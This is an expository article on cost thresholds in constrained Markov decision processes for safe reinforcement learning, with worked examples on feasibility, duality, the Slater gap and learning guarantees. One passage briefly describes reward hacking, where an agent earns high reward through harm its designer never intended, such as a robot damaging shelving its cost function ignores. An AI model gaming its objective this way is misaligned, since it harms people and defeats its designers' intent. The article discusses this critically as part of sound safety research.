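# Cost thresholds in constrained Markov decision processes for safe reinforcement learning, and the knowledge of cost ranges they require

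## Markov decision processes with a cost limit

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of a decision-maker that acts step by step to collect as much reward as it can while keeping the expected total of a separate quantity, the cost, at or below a fixed number called the cost threshold. CMDPs are the standard formulation in safe reinforcement learning, which studies how programs can learn by trial and error without doing unacceptable harm. The reward represents the task, the cost measures behaviour that people want to limit, and the threshold sets how much of that behaviour they will tolerate.

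The threshold must lie between the lowest cost that any behaviour can achieve and the cost of an agent that pursues reward alone. A lower threshold cannot be met, and a higher one has no effect.

### States, actions and rewards

The constrained model extends the ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), which can describe, for example, a robot that carries parts across a workshop where people also work. The *state* is everything relevant about the present moment, here the robot's position and speed and the positions of the people. An *action* is a command to the robot's motors. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities don't depend on anything earlier. At every step the robot receives a *reward*, here 1 for each part it delivers and 0 otherwise.

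A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a sequence of states, actions and rewards, and the sum of those rewards is the *return*. Many papers discount the sum: they multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. Discounting favours early rewards and keeps the sum finite when the process never ends. Since chance affects what happens, the quantity to maximise is the expected return,

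$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

In reinforcement learning the agent does not know the transition probabilities. It finds out what a policy is worth by running it.

### Adding the cost

A CMDP adds a cost function c, which charges a number at each step just as the reward function pays one. For the workshop robot, let c be 1 for every second it spends within a metre of a person and 0 otherwise. The expected total of these charges is the cost return, $J_c(\pi)$, with the same formula as above and c in place of r. The problem is then

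$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where d is the threshold. This is the form that Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, gave to the deep learning literature. They call the policies that satisfy the inequality feasible, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest return. A CMDP may have several costs, each with its own threshold (nearness to people and battery use, say), but one is enough to show how the thing works.

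Suppose the robot has three routes, and that a run lasts 1,000 seconds. Discounting can wait.

| Route | Parts delivered per run | Seconds near people per run |
|---|---|---|
| Straight through the hall | 10 | 60 |
| Around the benches | 8 | 20 |
| Outside corridor | 5 | 0 |

With d = 20, the best policy goes around the benches. With d = 30, the best policy chooses a route at random at the start of each run, driving straight through on a quarter of runs and going around on the rest, which averages 30 seconds near people and 8.5 parts. A CMDP can need this kind of randomisation, whereas an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proved that, in finite problems with K limits on long-run average cost, an optimal policy needs to randomise in at most K states.

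The standard constraint limits only the average cost $J_c$, so the mixture satisfies it even though the robot spends 60 seconds near people, twice the threshold, on one run in four. Because costs here are never negative, a mean of at most 30 still ensures that no more than half of the runs reach 60. A stronger guarantee about individual runs requires a different constraint. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mention two from earlier work, a cap on the probability that total cost exceeds some level and a cap on the expected cost of the worst fraction of runs.

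### Why the cost stays out of the reward

An alternative is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward for every second near a person and let an ordinary learner maximise $J_r - \lambda J_c$. For the workshop robot, driving straight through scores 10 − 60λ, going around the benches 8 − 20λ and the corridor 5. The robot therefore drives straight through if λ is below 0.05, goes around the benches if λ is between 0.05 and 0.15, and keeps to the corridor above that. A designer who would accept 20 seconds near people has to choose λ from the middle interval, but its ends depend on how many parts each route delivers, which nobody knows before training. If each part earns 5 points instead of 1, the interval moves to 0.25–0.75. Also, no λ singles out the mixture that was best for d = 30. At λ = 0.05 the two faster routes tie, so every mixture of them scores the same.

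Ray and colleagues point out that, in general, designers have no way to convert a desired level of safety into a penalty weight that they can check before running the algorithm. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too severe. A threshold avoids the conversion because the designer sets it in the units of the quantity that matters, in this case seconds. Ray and colleagues also observe that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, past which lowering the cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. The designer can set the threshold at that point, whereas a weighted sum keeps rewarding reductions in cost beyond it.

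Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, argue that separating cost from reward also prevents reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly on its reward function by doing something harmful that the designer never intended. This seems too strong, because the constraint protects only against harms that the cost function covers. A robot whose cost function measures only nearness to people could still knock over shelving without violating the constraint.

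Critics of constrained reinforcement learning object that somebody still has to write the cost function, and that the agent will be unsafe if they write it badly, so constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want. Ray and colleagues accept that the cost function needs specifying, but reply that the methods which learn reward functions from human data can learn cost functions too. They also conjecture that a list of "don'ts" should carry over between tasks better than a reward does, since a cost for striking a human is relevant whatever the robot is assembling. This is plausible for the cost function, but a threshold carries over much less easily, because a new task changes the routes the agent takes and the total cost it accumulates along them.

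### From linear programs to neural networks

CMDPs come from operations research and are older than safe reinforcement learning. Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, traces the use of linear programming for MDPs to several papers from 1960, and takes a chapter of Cyrus Derman's 1970 book as the starting point for MDPs with constraints. As an example of a natural constraint, he describes a firm that wants to minimise the total cost of its inventory while keeping shortages below a given number.

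The linear program makes the threshold problem easy in a way that later methods do not. Let $x_i(a)$ be the long-run share of time in which the system is in state i and takes action a. The average reward is the sum of $r_i(a)\,x_i(a)$ over all states and actions, and the average cost is the sum of $c_i(a)\,x_i(a)$. Both are linear in x. The conditions that x must satisfy to describe a real policy are also linear: the shares add up to 1, and the system enters each state as often as it leaves it. A cost threshold adds one more linear inequality. Solving the program gives the best x, and dividing $x_i(a)$ by the total share of state i gives the probability that the policy should choose action a in that state. Kallenberg shows that this method works when every policy settles into a single recurring set of states, and that other cases take more care. If the program has no solution, no policy meets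 the threshold, and the designer learns this before running the system.

Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, maximised the long-run average reward under a hard limit on the long-run average cost. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, class this work as Lagrange relaxation, which attaches a weight λ to the cost, solves the resulting ordinary problem, and adjusts λ until the cost meets the limit. This resembles the penalty method, except that the designer supplies the limit d and the calculation determines λ. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* brought both approaches together, and papers on safe reinforcement learning still cite it for the definition.

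These methods need a known model and few enough states to enumerate. A robot with continuous positions and a dozen sensor readings has neither. Achiam and colleagues pointed out this limitation in 2017, and trained neural network policies with thousands of parameters on simulated robots under cost constraints. Two years later, Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the common formalism for research on safe exploration and released a set of test environments for it.

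The inequality is the same for a neural network in an unknown environment, but the designer must now estimate $J_c(\pi)$ by running π and adding up the costs, and no longer has a step that detects an infeasible threshold. An agent with an infeasible threshold keeps exceeding it, and its training curves may look much like those of an agent with a bad learning algorithm.

### What the threshold adds up

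Papers that write the constraint as $J_c \le d$ use quite different definitions of $J_c$. Achiam and colleagues discount the cost as they do the reward. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues add up the costs of an episode (one run from start to reset) without discounting. Their cost is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for any other, so $d$ is easy to interpret as the average number of unsafe steps allowed per episode. Kallenberg, like Beutler and Ross, limits the long-run average cost per step.

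These conventions give very different costs for the same behaviour. Suppose the robot spends 20 of its 1,000 seconds near people. The episode cost is 20 and the average cost per step is 0.02, regardless of when those seconds occur. The discounted cost at γ = 0.99 is about 2 if the seconds are spread evenly over the run, about 18 if they all come at the start, and about 0.12 if they come in one stretch from second 500. A threshold of 20 is therefore strict in one paper and has almost no effect in another. A discounted threshold also gives little weight to harm late in a run, although that harm is just as bad for a person in the workshop.

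A stricter kind of constraint applies at every step separately. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, write it as $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c_t \mid s_t] \le \epsilon$ for all t, which means that the expected cost of the agent's next action must not exceed ε in any state. The expected discounted total is then at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ), so choosing ε = (1 − γ)d guarantees $J_c \le d$. However, a policy that satisfies the limit on the total may still violate the per-step limit. With γ = 0.99 and d = 2, ε is 0.02, so the robot may never take an action that has more than a 2% chance of counting as near a person, although the limit on the total would let it spend a second near someone deliberately.

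Zhang and colleagues consider a limit on total cost appropriate for quantities such as energy consumption, where only the sum matters, and a per-step limit indispensable for avoiding accidents. They also note that the per-step limit is hard to enforce directly because actions have delayed effects. For example, a vehicle that is already going too fast may have no single action that keeps the next step safe.

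### During training and afterwards

The inequality applies to a policy, and training passes through many policies before reaching the final one. Ray and colleagues stress that the CMDP framework defines which policies are acceptable but doesn't provide a way to stay among them while learning. This hardly matters in a simulator, where nobody gets hurt, but it matters when the agent learns in the real world. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced those test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that should learn to avoid accidents without having to experience any.

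Some methods aim for a safe policy at the end of training and others for safety throughout training, and results about the two are easily confused. Zhang and colleagues explicitly seek a safe final policy and do not try to rule out violations during training. Wendl and colleagues require $J_c(\pi_n) \le d$ for the policy of every training episode n. They assume that the agent starts with a cautious policy that satisfies the constraint and can return to it whenever the predicted cost is about to exceed the threshold. In the theoretical version of Achiam and colleagues' method, each update is likewise guaranteed to have a solution if the initial policy is feasible. Safety from the first step therefore requires starting with a policy whose cost is within d.

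Studies also differ in how they measure cost. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark studies compare algorithms by the return and cost of the final policy, which leaves out what happened during training. Ray and colleagues also report the cost rate, the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of steps. Multiplying this rate by the average episode length gives the average cost of a training episode, which one can compare with d. They concede that the measure can hide instability. Suppose d is 30, and the robot spends 100 seconds near people in each of its first 200 training runs and 10 seconds in each of the next 800. The average is 28, which is within the threshold, although 200 runs went far over it.

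In all of these versions, d comes from outside the model. Ray and colleagues describe it as a hyperparameter that a human selects, and their environments supply a cost at each step but no threshold. Choosing d was easy for the workshop robot because a table listed the cost of each route. No such table exists for an agent that has yet to learn any routes. A designer may have a good reason to allow at most 20 seconds, but that limit may still be one that no policy can meet, or one that the fastest policy already meets.

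## What has to be known about the range of costs

Even without a table of routes, a designer can find the largest cost of a single step from the cost function. The designer may also know the *achievable cost range*, which runs from the lowest cost return of any policy to the cost return of the policy that maximises reward alone. Or the designer may have one cautious policy whose cost return is below d. Such a policy is *strictly feasible*, and the difference between d and its cost return is the *Slater gap*, named after the mathematician Morton Slater.

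The maximum cost per step is easy to find but gives little information about the range. If a strictly feasible policy exists, the lower end of the range is below the threshold d, and much of CMDP theory assumes that such a policy exists.

A small example helps compare these kinds of knowledge. An agent has only one state, so its choices never affect its later options. At each step it chooses to go slow, go fast or sprint. The episode never ends and the discount factor γ is 0.99, so a constant amount per step gives a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 times that amount.

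| Action | Reward per step | Cost per step | Reward return | Cost return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
| Fast | 2 | 0.5 | 200 | 50 |
| Sprint | 2.4 | 0.9 | 240 | 90 |

No policy costs less than always going slow, and an agent that ignores cost always sprints. The achievable cost range is therefore 10 to 90.

### The largest cost of a single step

If no step costs more than $c_{\max}$, then no policy has a discounted cost return above

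$$c_{\max}(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, let the threshold be any number from 0 to this ceiling. In the example, $c_{\max}$ is 0.9 and the ceiling is 90, which is also the upper end of the achievable range.

That is a coincidence. Suppose the agent could also ram a wall, for no reward and a cost of 5. The ceiling would rise to 500, but the range would still be 10 to 90, because an agent that maximises reward never rams the wall. If going fast earned 2.5 instead of 2, the reward-maximising agent would go fast, and the upper end would drop to 50. If the agent could not go slow, the lower end would rise to 50. Neither of these last two changes would affect $c_{\max}$. We can conclude from the ceiling only that any threshold above it has no effect.

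The maximum possible cost of an episode can be far above the thresholds that people use. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) train simulated robots in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe interaction. An episode's total cost can therefore reach 1,000, while their thresholds for three navigation tasks are 5, 8 and 25. Knowing the maximum does not help in choosing among these thresholds.

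The lowest achievable cost depends on the cost function and the environment, but not on the reward. Brahmanage and Kumar define $V_C^*(s)$ as the lowest discounted cost that any policy can incur from state s, so some policy meets a threshold δ from s exactly when $V_C^*(s) \le \delta$. Finding this minimum is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with cost minimisation as the only objective. Brahmanage and Kumar estimate it from a fixed set of recorded data, since one of their applications is steering ships through the Singapore Strait, where an agent can't be allowed to learn by trial and error. The estimate may be too high if no ship in the records sailed as cautiously as it could have.

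The upper end of the range also depends on the reward, so it can change whenever the task does. Researchers usually measure it by training an agent without the constraint, which the next section discusses.

### Infeasible, binding and slack thresholds

In the example, d = 5 is *infeasible*, because even an agent that always goes slow has a cost return of 10. A threshold of d = 95 is *slack*, because an agent that always sprints has a cost return of 90, so it can collect a reward of 240, just as it would without a constraint.

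A threshold of 45 is *binding*, meaning that it changes the best policy. Always going fast costs 50, which exceeds the threshold, and always going slow leaves 35 of it unused. The agent does better by going fast with probability p at each step and slow otherwise. Its cost return is then 10 + 40p, which equals 45 when p = 7/8, and its reward return is 100 + 100 × 7/8 = 187.5. It could also reach a cost of 45 by mixing slow with sprint, but its reward return would be only 161.25. With d = 70, the best policy goes fast half the time and sprints the other half, for a reward return of 220.

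A slack threshold can be harder to notice than an infeasible one. The agent learns the task and its measured cost stays below d, so a designer could easily credit the constraint for behaviour that the reward alone would have produced. This matters if conditions change, because nobody has tested whether the constraint works.

### The best reward at each threshold

Let V(d) be the highest reward return of any policy that meets the threshold d, with V(d) = −∞ if no policy does. In the example,

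$$V(d)=\begin{cases}-\infty & \text{if } d<10,\\ 100+2.5\,(d-10) & \text{if } 10\le d\le 50,\\ 200+(d-50) & \text{if } 50\le d\le 90,\\ 240 & \text{if } d\ge 90.\end{cases}$$

The slope of this function is the Lagrange multiplier λ, the reward gained per unit increase in the threshold d. It is 2.5 at d = 45, 1 at d = 70 and 0 at d = 95. Setting the threshold at 45 instead of 50 therefore gives up 5 × 2.5 = 12.5 of reward. At d = 50, where the slope changes, any λ from 1 to 2.5 is valid.

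The slope never increases as d grows, so V is concave. This is true of CMDPs in general, and the proof is short. Take the best policy for a threshold $d_1$ and the best policy for a threshold $d_2$. At the start of each run, choose the first with probability μ and the second with probability 1 − μ. The expected cost of this mixture is at most $\mu d_1 + (1-\mu) d_2$, and its expected reward is $\mu V(d_1) + (1-\mu) V(d_2)$. The best policy for the intermediate threshold must do at least as well, so

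$$V(\mu d_1 + (1-\mu) d_2) \ge \mu V(d_1) + (1-\mu) V(d_2).$$

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves this inequality and calls V the perturbation function. If either threshold is infeasible, the right-hand side is −∞ and the inequality holds trivially.

Because the curve is concave, a designer who has measured only slow and sprint, at the points (10, 100) and (90, 240), knows that the best policy for d = 45 earns at least 161.25, the value on the straight line between them. The true value is 187.5, so the line can be well below the curve.

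The proof depends on randomisation. If the agent in the example had to pick one speed and keep to it, V would be a step function with jumps at 10, 50 and 90, which is not concave. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) extends the concavity result to deterministic policies in problems with continuous states and actions.

As with the workshop robot, no fixed penalty makes the best mixture score higher than all others, even if the designer knows λ exactly. With a penalty of 2.5 per unit of cost, every mixture of slow and fast scores 75, so a learner could settle on always fast, which violates the constraint. Lagrangian methods, which a later section covers, change λ during training.

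### The linear program and its dual

The linear program that Kallenberg describes for long-run averages has a discounted counterpart. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s:

$$x(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

This is the *occupancy measure* of the policy. The reward return is the sum of r(s, a) x(s, a) over all states and actions, and the cost return is the same sum with c in place of r. If μ(s) is the probability that a run starts in s, the program is

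$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,x(s,a) \le d,$$

$$\sum_a x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s'.$$

The equation for s′ requires the discounted number of visits to a state to equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted number of arrivals. With one state, this means the three values of x must add up to 100. For d = 45, the solution is 12.5 for slow, 87.5 for fast and 0 for sprint. Dividing by 100 gives probabilities of 1/8 for slow and 7/8 for fast.

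A designer who knows the transition probabilities can find the achievable cost range with the same program. Minimising the cost return over all valid x gives the lower end, 10. Removing the cost constraint and maximising reward gives the sprint policy, whose cost return of 90 is the upper end. If several policies tie for the highest reward, the threshold becomes slack at the lowest cost return among them. These two calculations give the range where d has to lie, but the designer can't do them in reinforcement learning, where the transition probabilities are unknown.

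The multiplier comes from a second problem, the *dual*. For any λ ≥ 0, consider the highest value of $J_r(\pi) + \lambda(d - J_c(\pi))$ over all policies, whether or not they meet the threshold. A policy that does meet it has $d - J_c(\pi) \ge 0$, so this maximum is at least V(d). Every λ therefore gives an upper bound on the best reward, and the dual problem is to find the lowest bound. For d = 45, the bound is

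$$D(\lambda) = 45\lambda + \max(100 - 10\lambda,\ 200 - 50\lambda,\ 240 - 90\lambda).$$

| λ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D(λ) | 240 | 195 | 190 | 187.5 | 205 |

The lowest bound is 187.5, which is exactly V(45). When the two problems have the same value, *strong duality* holds.

For d = 5, the same calculation gives D(λ) = 100 − 5λ when λ is above 2.5. This keeps falling as λ grows, so no finite λ is optimal. For d = 95, the lowest bound is at λ = 0. Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how λ tends to infinity when a learning algorithm must keep each new policy close to the previous one and no nearby policy meets the threshold. The penalty on cost then becomes huge. A threshold can therefore be infeasible for a single update even though it lies within the achievable cost range.

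Strong duality holds even though the return is not concave in the policy. Suppose an agent has to press the correct button in two rooms, one after the other, to earn a reward of 1, and a wrong press ends the run. If it presses correctly with probability p in each room, it earns p² on average. At p = 1/2 it earns 1/4, which is less than 1/2, the average of what it earns at p = 0 and p = 1. Choosing between those two policies with equal probability before each run does earn 1/2. This mixture has the same occupancy measure as an ordinary policy that presses correctly half the time in the first room and always in the second, which the agent reaches only after a correct press. The problem is linear in the occupancy measure x, so it has no duality gap. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also notes that CMDPs have no duality gap although they are not convex problems.

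The general theorem in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* requires concavity and Slater's condition, which is that a strictly feasible policy exists. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that strong duality can fail when the constraint must hold for a whole set of possible transition probabilities. A plausible reason is that the worst transition probabilities differ between policies, so the mixing argument for a single model no longer applies.

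### A bound on the multiplier

A strictly feasible policy limits how large λ can be. Let λ* be the optimal multiplier, $J_r^*$ the best feasible reward return, and $\tilde\pi$ a policy with $J_c(\tilde\pi) < d$. Strong duality implies that no policy scores more than $J_r^*$ at λ*, so in particular

$$J_r(\tilde\pi) + \lambda^*\,(d - J_c(\tilde\pi)) \le J_r^*.$$

Since the Slater gap $d - J_c(\tilde\pi)$ is positive, dividing by it gives

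$$\lambda^* \le \frac{J_r^* - J_r(\tilde\pi)}{d - J_c(\tilde\pi)}.$$

For d = 45 and the slow policy, the bound is (187.5 − 100)/(45 − 10) = 2.5, which equals the true multiplier because slow is part of the optimal mixture. A worse choice of $\tilde\pi$ gives a looser bound. For example, going slow 70% of the time and sprinting the other 30% has a reward return of 142 and a cost return of 34, so the bound is about 4.1. At d = 70, the slow policy gives a bound of 2, although the true multiplier is 1.

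The numerator contains $J_r^*$, which the designer doesn't know before solving the problem, but an upper limit on returns can replace it. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) scales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and obtains λ* ≤ 1/δ, where δ is the Slater gap. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) has a bound of the same form for the sum of the multipliers when there are several constraints. In the example, returns lie between 0 and 240. At d = 45, slow has a gap of 35, so the crude bound is 240/35, or about 6.9. At d = 11, the gap is only 1 and the bound is 240. The true multiplier is 2.5 in both cases.

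The multiplier also limits how much reward an agent can gain by breaking the constraint. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* proves that the gain is at most λ* times the violation. At d = 45, a policy that exceeds the threshold by 10 can therefore gain at most 25. The best policy with a cost return of 55 earns 205, a gain of 17.5.

The largest possible Slater gap is d minus the lower end of the achievable range. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) calls it the Slater constant and treats it as a measure of the size of the feasible region. With a lower end of 10, the largest gap is 35 at d = 45, 0 at d = 10 and −5 at d = 5. Assuming that a strictly feasible policy exists is therefore the same as assuming that d is above the lower end.

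The strength of this assumption depends on where the threshold d came from. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) calls the assumption mild in practice because people usually know a strictly feasible policy. That is reasonable for a robot that can stand still at no cost, since standing still is strictly feasible for any positive threshold. It is much less reasonable for an aircraft in flight, which has no such option, or for a threshold copied from a different task. In the example, the assumption is false if the designer picks d = 5.

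A large gap also protects against errors in the cost function. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) considers a cost function that can shift by up to δ at every step, and notes that a policy whose margin exceeds δ/(1 − γ) remains strictly feasible. At γ = 0.99, a per-step error of 0.01 can change a cost return by 1. With d = 45, the slow policy would remain strictly feasible under any per-step error below 0.35.

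### Putting the threshold and the range on the same scale

Knowing the range is no use if the threshold follows a different convention. Liu, Cen and colleagues faced this problem because their algorithm estimates discounted costs, while their limits apply to the undiscounted total of an episode. Suppose an episode has T steps and the limit on its total is $d_T$. If the cost is equally likely to arise at every step, each step contributes $d_T/T$ on average, and the matching discounted threshold is

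$$d = \frac{d_T}{T}\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}) = d_T\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{T(1-\gamma)}.$$

For a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, this gives almost exactly 2.5.

In the slow, fast and sprint example, discounted costs range from 10 to 90, so a limit of 25 on discounted cost looks binding. If 25 is instead a limit on the episode total, it is infeasible, because its discounted equivalent is 2.5. Without discounting, 1,000 steps cost 100 going slow and 900 sprinting, so an episode total of 25 is below the minimum.

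The conversion is exact in that example if the agent uses the same probabilities at every step, because its expected cost per step never changes. In other cases it can be badly wrong, because discounting gives little weight to late costs. An agent that behaved safely for 500 steps and then incurred a cost of 1 on every remaining step would satisfy the converted threshold, even though its undiscounted cost would be 500, twenty times the intended limit.

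It can be unclear whether a published threshold limits discounted or undiscounted cost. Yang and colleagues write their constraint with discounting and set γ to 0.99, but they use thresholds of 5, 8 and 25 with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. A threshold of 25 allows 25 unsafe steps per episode if cost is undiscounted, but about 250 if it is discounted and the unsafe steps are spread evenly over a full episode. The paper's multiplier update compares the threshold d with an estimate of discounted cost, which supports the discounted reading, but anyone reusing the number should check how the code treats it.

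### What guarantees about learning take for granted

A learning agent has to act before it knows which policies are feasible. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) ask how far it can avoid violations while it learns. They study problems with finite numbers of states |S| and actions |A|, episodes of H steps and costs between 0 and 1 per step. The cost return is the undiscounted sum of the costs in an episode. The agent runs K episodes and starts without knowing the transition probabilities, rewards or costs. Its *regret* is the total reward it loses compared with running the best feasible policy from the start.

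Several earlier algorithms limited regret growth to about √K, but their total violation grew at the same rate. An algorithm by Zheng and Ratliff avoided violations, but it required knowing the transition probabilities in advance.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues first assume that the designer has a strictly feasible policy $\pi_0$ and knows its cost return $c_0$, although they show in an appendix how to do without the exact value of $c_0$. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, then has zero violation in every episode with high probability, and its regret still grows as √K.

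1. Before each episode, the algorithm estimates the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from past data. It raises the estimated cost of each action by an amount that shrinks as the agent gains experience with it, so the result is pessimistic.
2. The agent runs $\pi_0$ until the pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between $c_0$ and d.
3. After that, the algorithm considers every policy whose pessimistic cost is within d. A linear program with about |S||A|H variables picks the one with the highest optimistic reward, so the agent tries actions that it knows little about, but only within the safe set.

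In a 1,000-step version of the running example with an undiscounted threshold of 450, $\pi_0$ could be the slow policy, which costs 100. The agent would keep following the slow policy until its pessimistic estimate of that cost dropped below 275.

A small Slater gap raises the bounds on both regret and the number of episodes spent running $\pi_0$. The main term of the regret bound is proportional to 1/(d − $c_0$). When the gap is below 1, the episode bound grows as H⁴|S|³|A|/(d − $c_0$)², apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the gap quadruples the bound. Even with 10 states, 3 actions, 10 steps per episode and a gap of 1, this expression comes to 30 million episodes. Actual learning may be far quicker than this worst-case bound, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

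In the second setting, the designer knows that a strictly feasible policy with cost return $c_0$ exists, but not which policy it is. The algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, tightens the threshold by an amount that shrinks over time, which makes λ rise faster after a violation. Total violation stays below a constant however many episodes the agent runs, and regret again grows as √K. The agent still violates the constraint in early episodes, partly because the tightened threshold may be infeasible at first.

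Mixtures of policies can attain every cost between two policies' costs, so $c_0$ can be any number from the lowest achievable cost up to $d$, though a value close to $d$ weakens the guarantee. This makes $c_0$ easier to supply, but the designer must still know something about the lowest achievable cost and may not have that information.

The bound on total violation also allows safe episodes to cancel unsafe ones, because it sums $J_c(\pi_k) - d$ over all episodes, including negative terms, before comparing the total with zero. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) calls this soft violation and contrasts it with hard violation, which sums only the positive terms. Suppose d is 50 in the running example and the agent alternates between sprinting for one episode, at a cost of 90, and going slow for the next, at a cost of 10. After 1,000 episodes, its soft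 violation is zero and its hard violation is 500 × 40 = 20,000.

Later work requires less prior knowledge. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) addresses the stricter measure and assumes only that some unknown strictly feasible policy exists. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an algorithm for a learner that knows neither a safe policy nor its costs. The algorithm first uses a limited number of episodes to find a safe policy and measure its costs, and with high probability every policy it runs afterwards is safe. The total violation is bounded by a constant, but all of it may occur in that first phase. The agent may therefore break the constraint to acquire the missing knowledge, which is acceptable in a laboratory but may not be in a vehicle on the road.

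*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) does not assume that a strictly feasible policy exists. When the constraints come from a fixed but unknown distribution, it bounds both regret and violation by about √T over T episodes, and it also gives guarantees for the measure that ignores safe episodes. This result is relevant to cases like d = 10 in the example, where slow meets the threshold exactly. It cannot help when d = 5, because every policy then exceeds the threshold by at least 5 in every episode.

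Some results that use the Slater gap require it to be very large. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) assumes in part of its analysis that the gap ρ is at least $T^{-1/8} H\sqrt{112m}$, where m is the number of constraints. The gap can't exceed H, so even with a single constraint this assumption cannot hold until T reaches 112⁴, about 157 million episodes.

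For continuous states and actions, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that safe exploration is generally ill-posed without prior knowledge, because no one can certify any policy as safe. They assume an approximate model of the environment, which could come from recorded data or a simulator, with a known bound on its error. They also assume that at least one policy has an expected episode cost of at most d − Δ, for some positive Δ, in every environment consistent with that bound. This is a stronger assumption than that some policy is safe in the true environment. A less accurate model leaves more environments possible, so a policy that is safe in all of them is harder to find, and the designer may have to raise d.

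Yang and colleagues also hold that training without violations requires prior knowledge, which they obtain by training a "guide" in a controlled setting where violations are acceptable. The guide is trained on the cost signal and a bonus for moving around, without the reward of the eventual task. In the real task, a second policy, the student, starts each episode, and the guide takes over after the first unsafe step. In tests on three simulated navigation tasks, only this method and one with access to an expert policy for the task stayed safe throughout training. Two standard algorithms that started from pre-trained policies did not, so starting with a safe policy was not enough without a way to return to it. The comparison doesn't count violations during the guide's training. The method also assumes that actions have the same cost returns in both settings and that the threshold in the controlled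 setting is no higher than the one in the real task.

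## How cost thresholds are chosen in practice

The *unconstrained cost* is the cost return of an agent trained on reward alone. If the agent has learned its task well, this is the upper end of the achievable cost range. Some researchers measure it and set the threshold at a fraction of it. Others use the same threshold for every task in a benchmark, or a higher one for harder tasks. Outside research, the threshold may come from a regulation or an engineering specification.

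### Half the speed of an unconstrained agent

Zhang and colleagues, in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, trained six simulated robots to walk or swim under a speed limit. To set each limit, they first trained an agent without any constraint, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. After a million steps of experience, they measured the agent's speed, based the threshold on half of it, and trained new agents under that threshold.

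The table gives the six thresholds, each of which implies an unconstrained cost twice as large. The last two columns come from a separate test of FOCOPS, the paper's algorithm, and compare its agents with an unconstrained PPO agent.

| Robot | Threshold | Implied unconstrained cost | Cost relative to PPO | Reward relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.12 | 206 | 55% | 83% |
| HalfCheetah | 151.99 | 304 | 47% | 42% |
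| Hopper | 82.75 | 166 | 50% | 101% |
| Humanoid | 20.14 | 40 | 52% | 87% |
| Swimmer | 24.52 | 49 | 51% | 37% |
| Walker2d | 81.89 | 164 | 50% | 87% |

The main text of the paper defines the thresholds by speed, while an appendix refers to fractions of the unconstrained cost. The two definitions agree because the cost of a step is the robot's speed, which is $|v_x|$ for a robot that moves along a line and $\sqrt{v_x^2+v_y^2}$ for one that moves on a plane. A robot that halves its speed at every step therefore also halves its cost return. The measured costs are consistent with this, since they are all close to half of PPO's.

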